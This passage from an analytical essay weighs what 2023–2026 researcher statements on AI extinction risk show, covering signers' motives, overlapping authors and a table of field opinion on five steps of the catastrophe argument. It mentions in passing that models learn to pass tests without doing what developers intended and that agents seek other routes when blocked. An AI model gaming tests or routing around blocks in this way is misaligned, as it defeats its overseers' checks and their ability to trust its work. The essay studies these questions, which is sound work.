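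Narayanan and Kapoor use the comparison to electricity to argue that AI is a normal technology, so a person could sign for Weidinger's reason while doubting most of the five steps. Gao's reason is close to the standard argument for catastrophe. A newspaper that reports only the number of signatures doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a different kind of reason. He signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, meaning everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Joint statements can do this well. Researchers in natural language processing badly misjudged their colleagues' opinions in 2022, and a public list of names can correct that sort of mistake.

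It can also create a new default attitude. A newcomer in 2026 can assume that eminent researchers have good reasons to worry about AI, and feel as little need to check as a newcomer before 2012 who assumed they had good reasons not to worry.

The same people also appear in several sources, so an outsider who treats each source as separate evidence will count some people three times. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement and co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion, and Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report. Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote that paper and signed the 2026 statement. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 leading researchers also backed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had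 warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI irreversibly.

Campaigners sometimes claim much more agreement than the signatures support. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for trying to build AI that can improve itself (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*). It begins "Experts agree". But the employees who signed in July, including some of the people best placed to know, had written that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress.

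### Reasons to sign and reasons not to

Signers may have commercial motives. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese report on the July statement, points out that regulation helps the largest companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. It also accepts that the signers have seen AI's abilities grow faster than people can test and repair the systems. The same person can have seen this and also stand to gain from regulation. Executives can also support a slowdown that applies to everyone while continuing to race, because it hurts a company much less than slowing down alone.

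Social pressure probably mattered as well. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July statement, so many employees ran little risk by agreeing with their bosses in public, and some may have found it awkward to refuse. The attack on Hugging Face, a week before the statement came out, also played a part. Some signers may have been thinking about the subject for years, and others for a few days.

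There are pressures in the other direction too. Employees often own shares whose value depends on their company staying ahead. The US government has also resisted slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Those reactions came in September, too late to affect the first signers, but they give anyone who has not yet signed a reason to keep quiet.

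A missing signature is therefore even harder to interpret than a signature. Most employees of these companies didn't sign, and some may never have seen the text. Others may have thought the risk negligible, distrusted the US government or considered the request too weak. Ilya Sutskever, who did sign, warned that a badly designed system could make things worse, and someone slightly more worried about that could have decided not to sign. Academics couldn't sign because the statement was for company employees.

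### How far the field has moved on each step

The table gives a rough judgment of where the wider field stands on each of the five steps.

| Step | Who has examined it | State of opinion in the wider field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Many researchers, through their own work | Close to a considered verdict that AI can far exceed people in many skills; divided on an intelligence explosion |
| 2. Goals | People who build and test AI agents | Close to a considered verdict that AI can plan and act towards goals |
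| 3. Misalignment | A growing research community | Examined in current systems; no verdict on much more capable ones |
| 4. Instrumental convergence | Mostly safety researchers and a few critics | Largely a default attitude |
| 5. Failure to stop it | Some company staff and policy researchers | Examined in parts; no verdict |

The field has moved furthest on the first two steps, mainly because researchers could watch the systems improve. They could see without reading Nick Bostrom that AI could do their programming, and that an agent would look for another way when something blocked its path. But this evidence concerns current systems and doesn't show how quickly AI could improve itself, so the first step still includes a large open question.

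Misalignment has become an ordinary engineering problem as well as a philosophical one, since developers regularly find that a model has learned to pass a test without doing what they wanted. Most researchers would probably accept that this happens. Yann LeCun disagrees with Bengio about whether it would continue in systems much more capable than people, and no survey has shown what the rest of the field thinks.

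Researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence has changed least. Most respondents to Field's 2025 survey had at most heard of the term. More researchers may have learned about the idea since then because of the Hugging Face attack, but the July statement doesn't mention the idea, and a researcher can follow the public debate about the pace of AI without coming across it.

On the fifth step, the July signers write that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They work inside those companies, so this claim is closer to testimony than to a forecast. They have no such advantage in judging whether governments will act in time or whether the tools they ask for would work.
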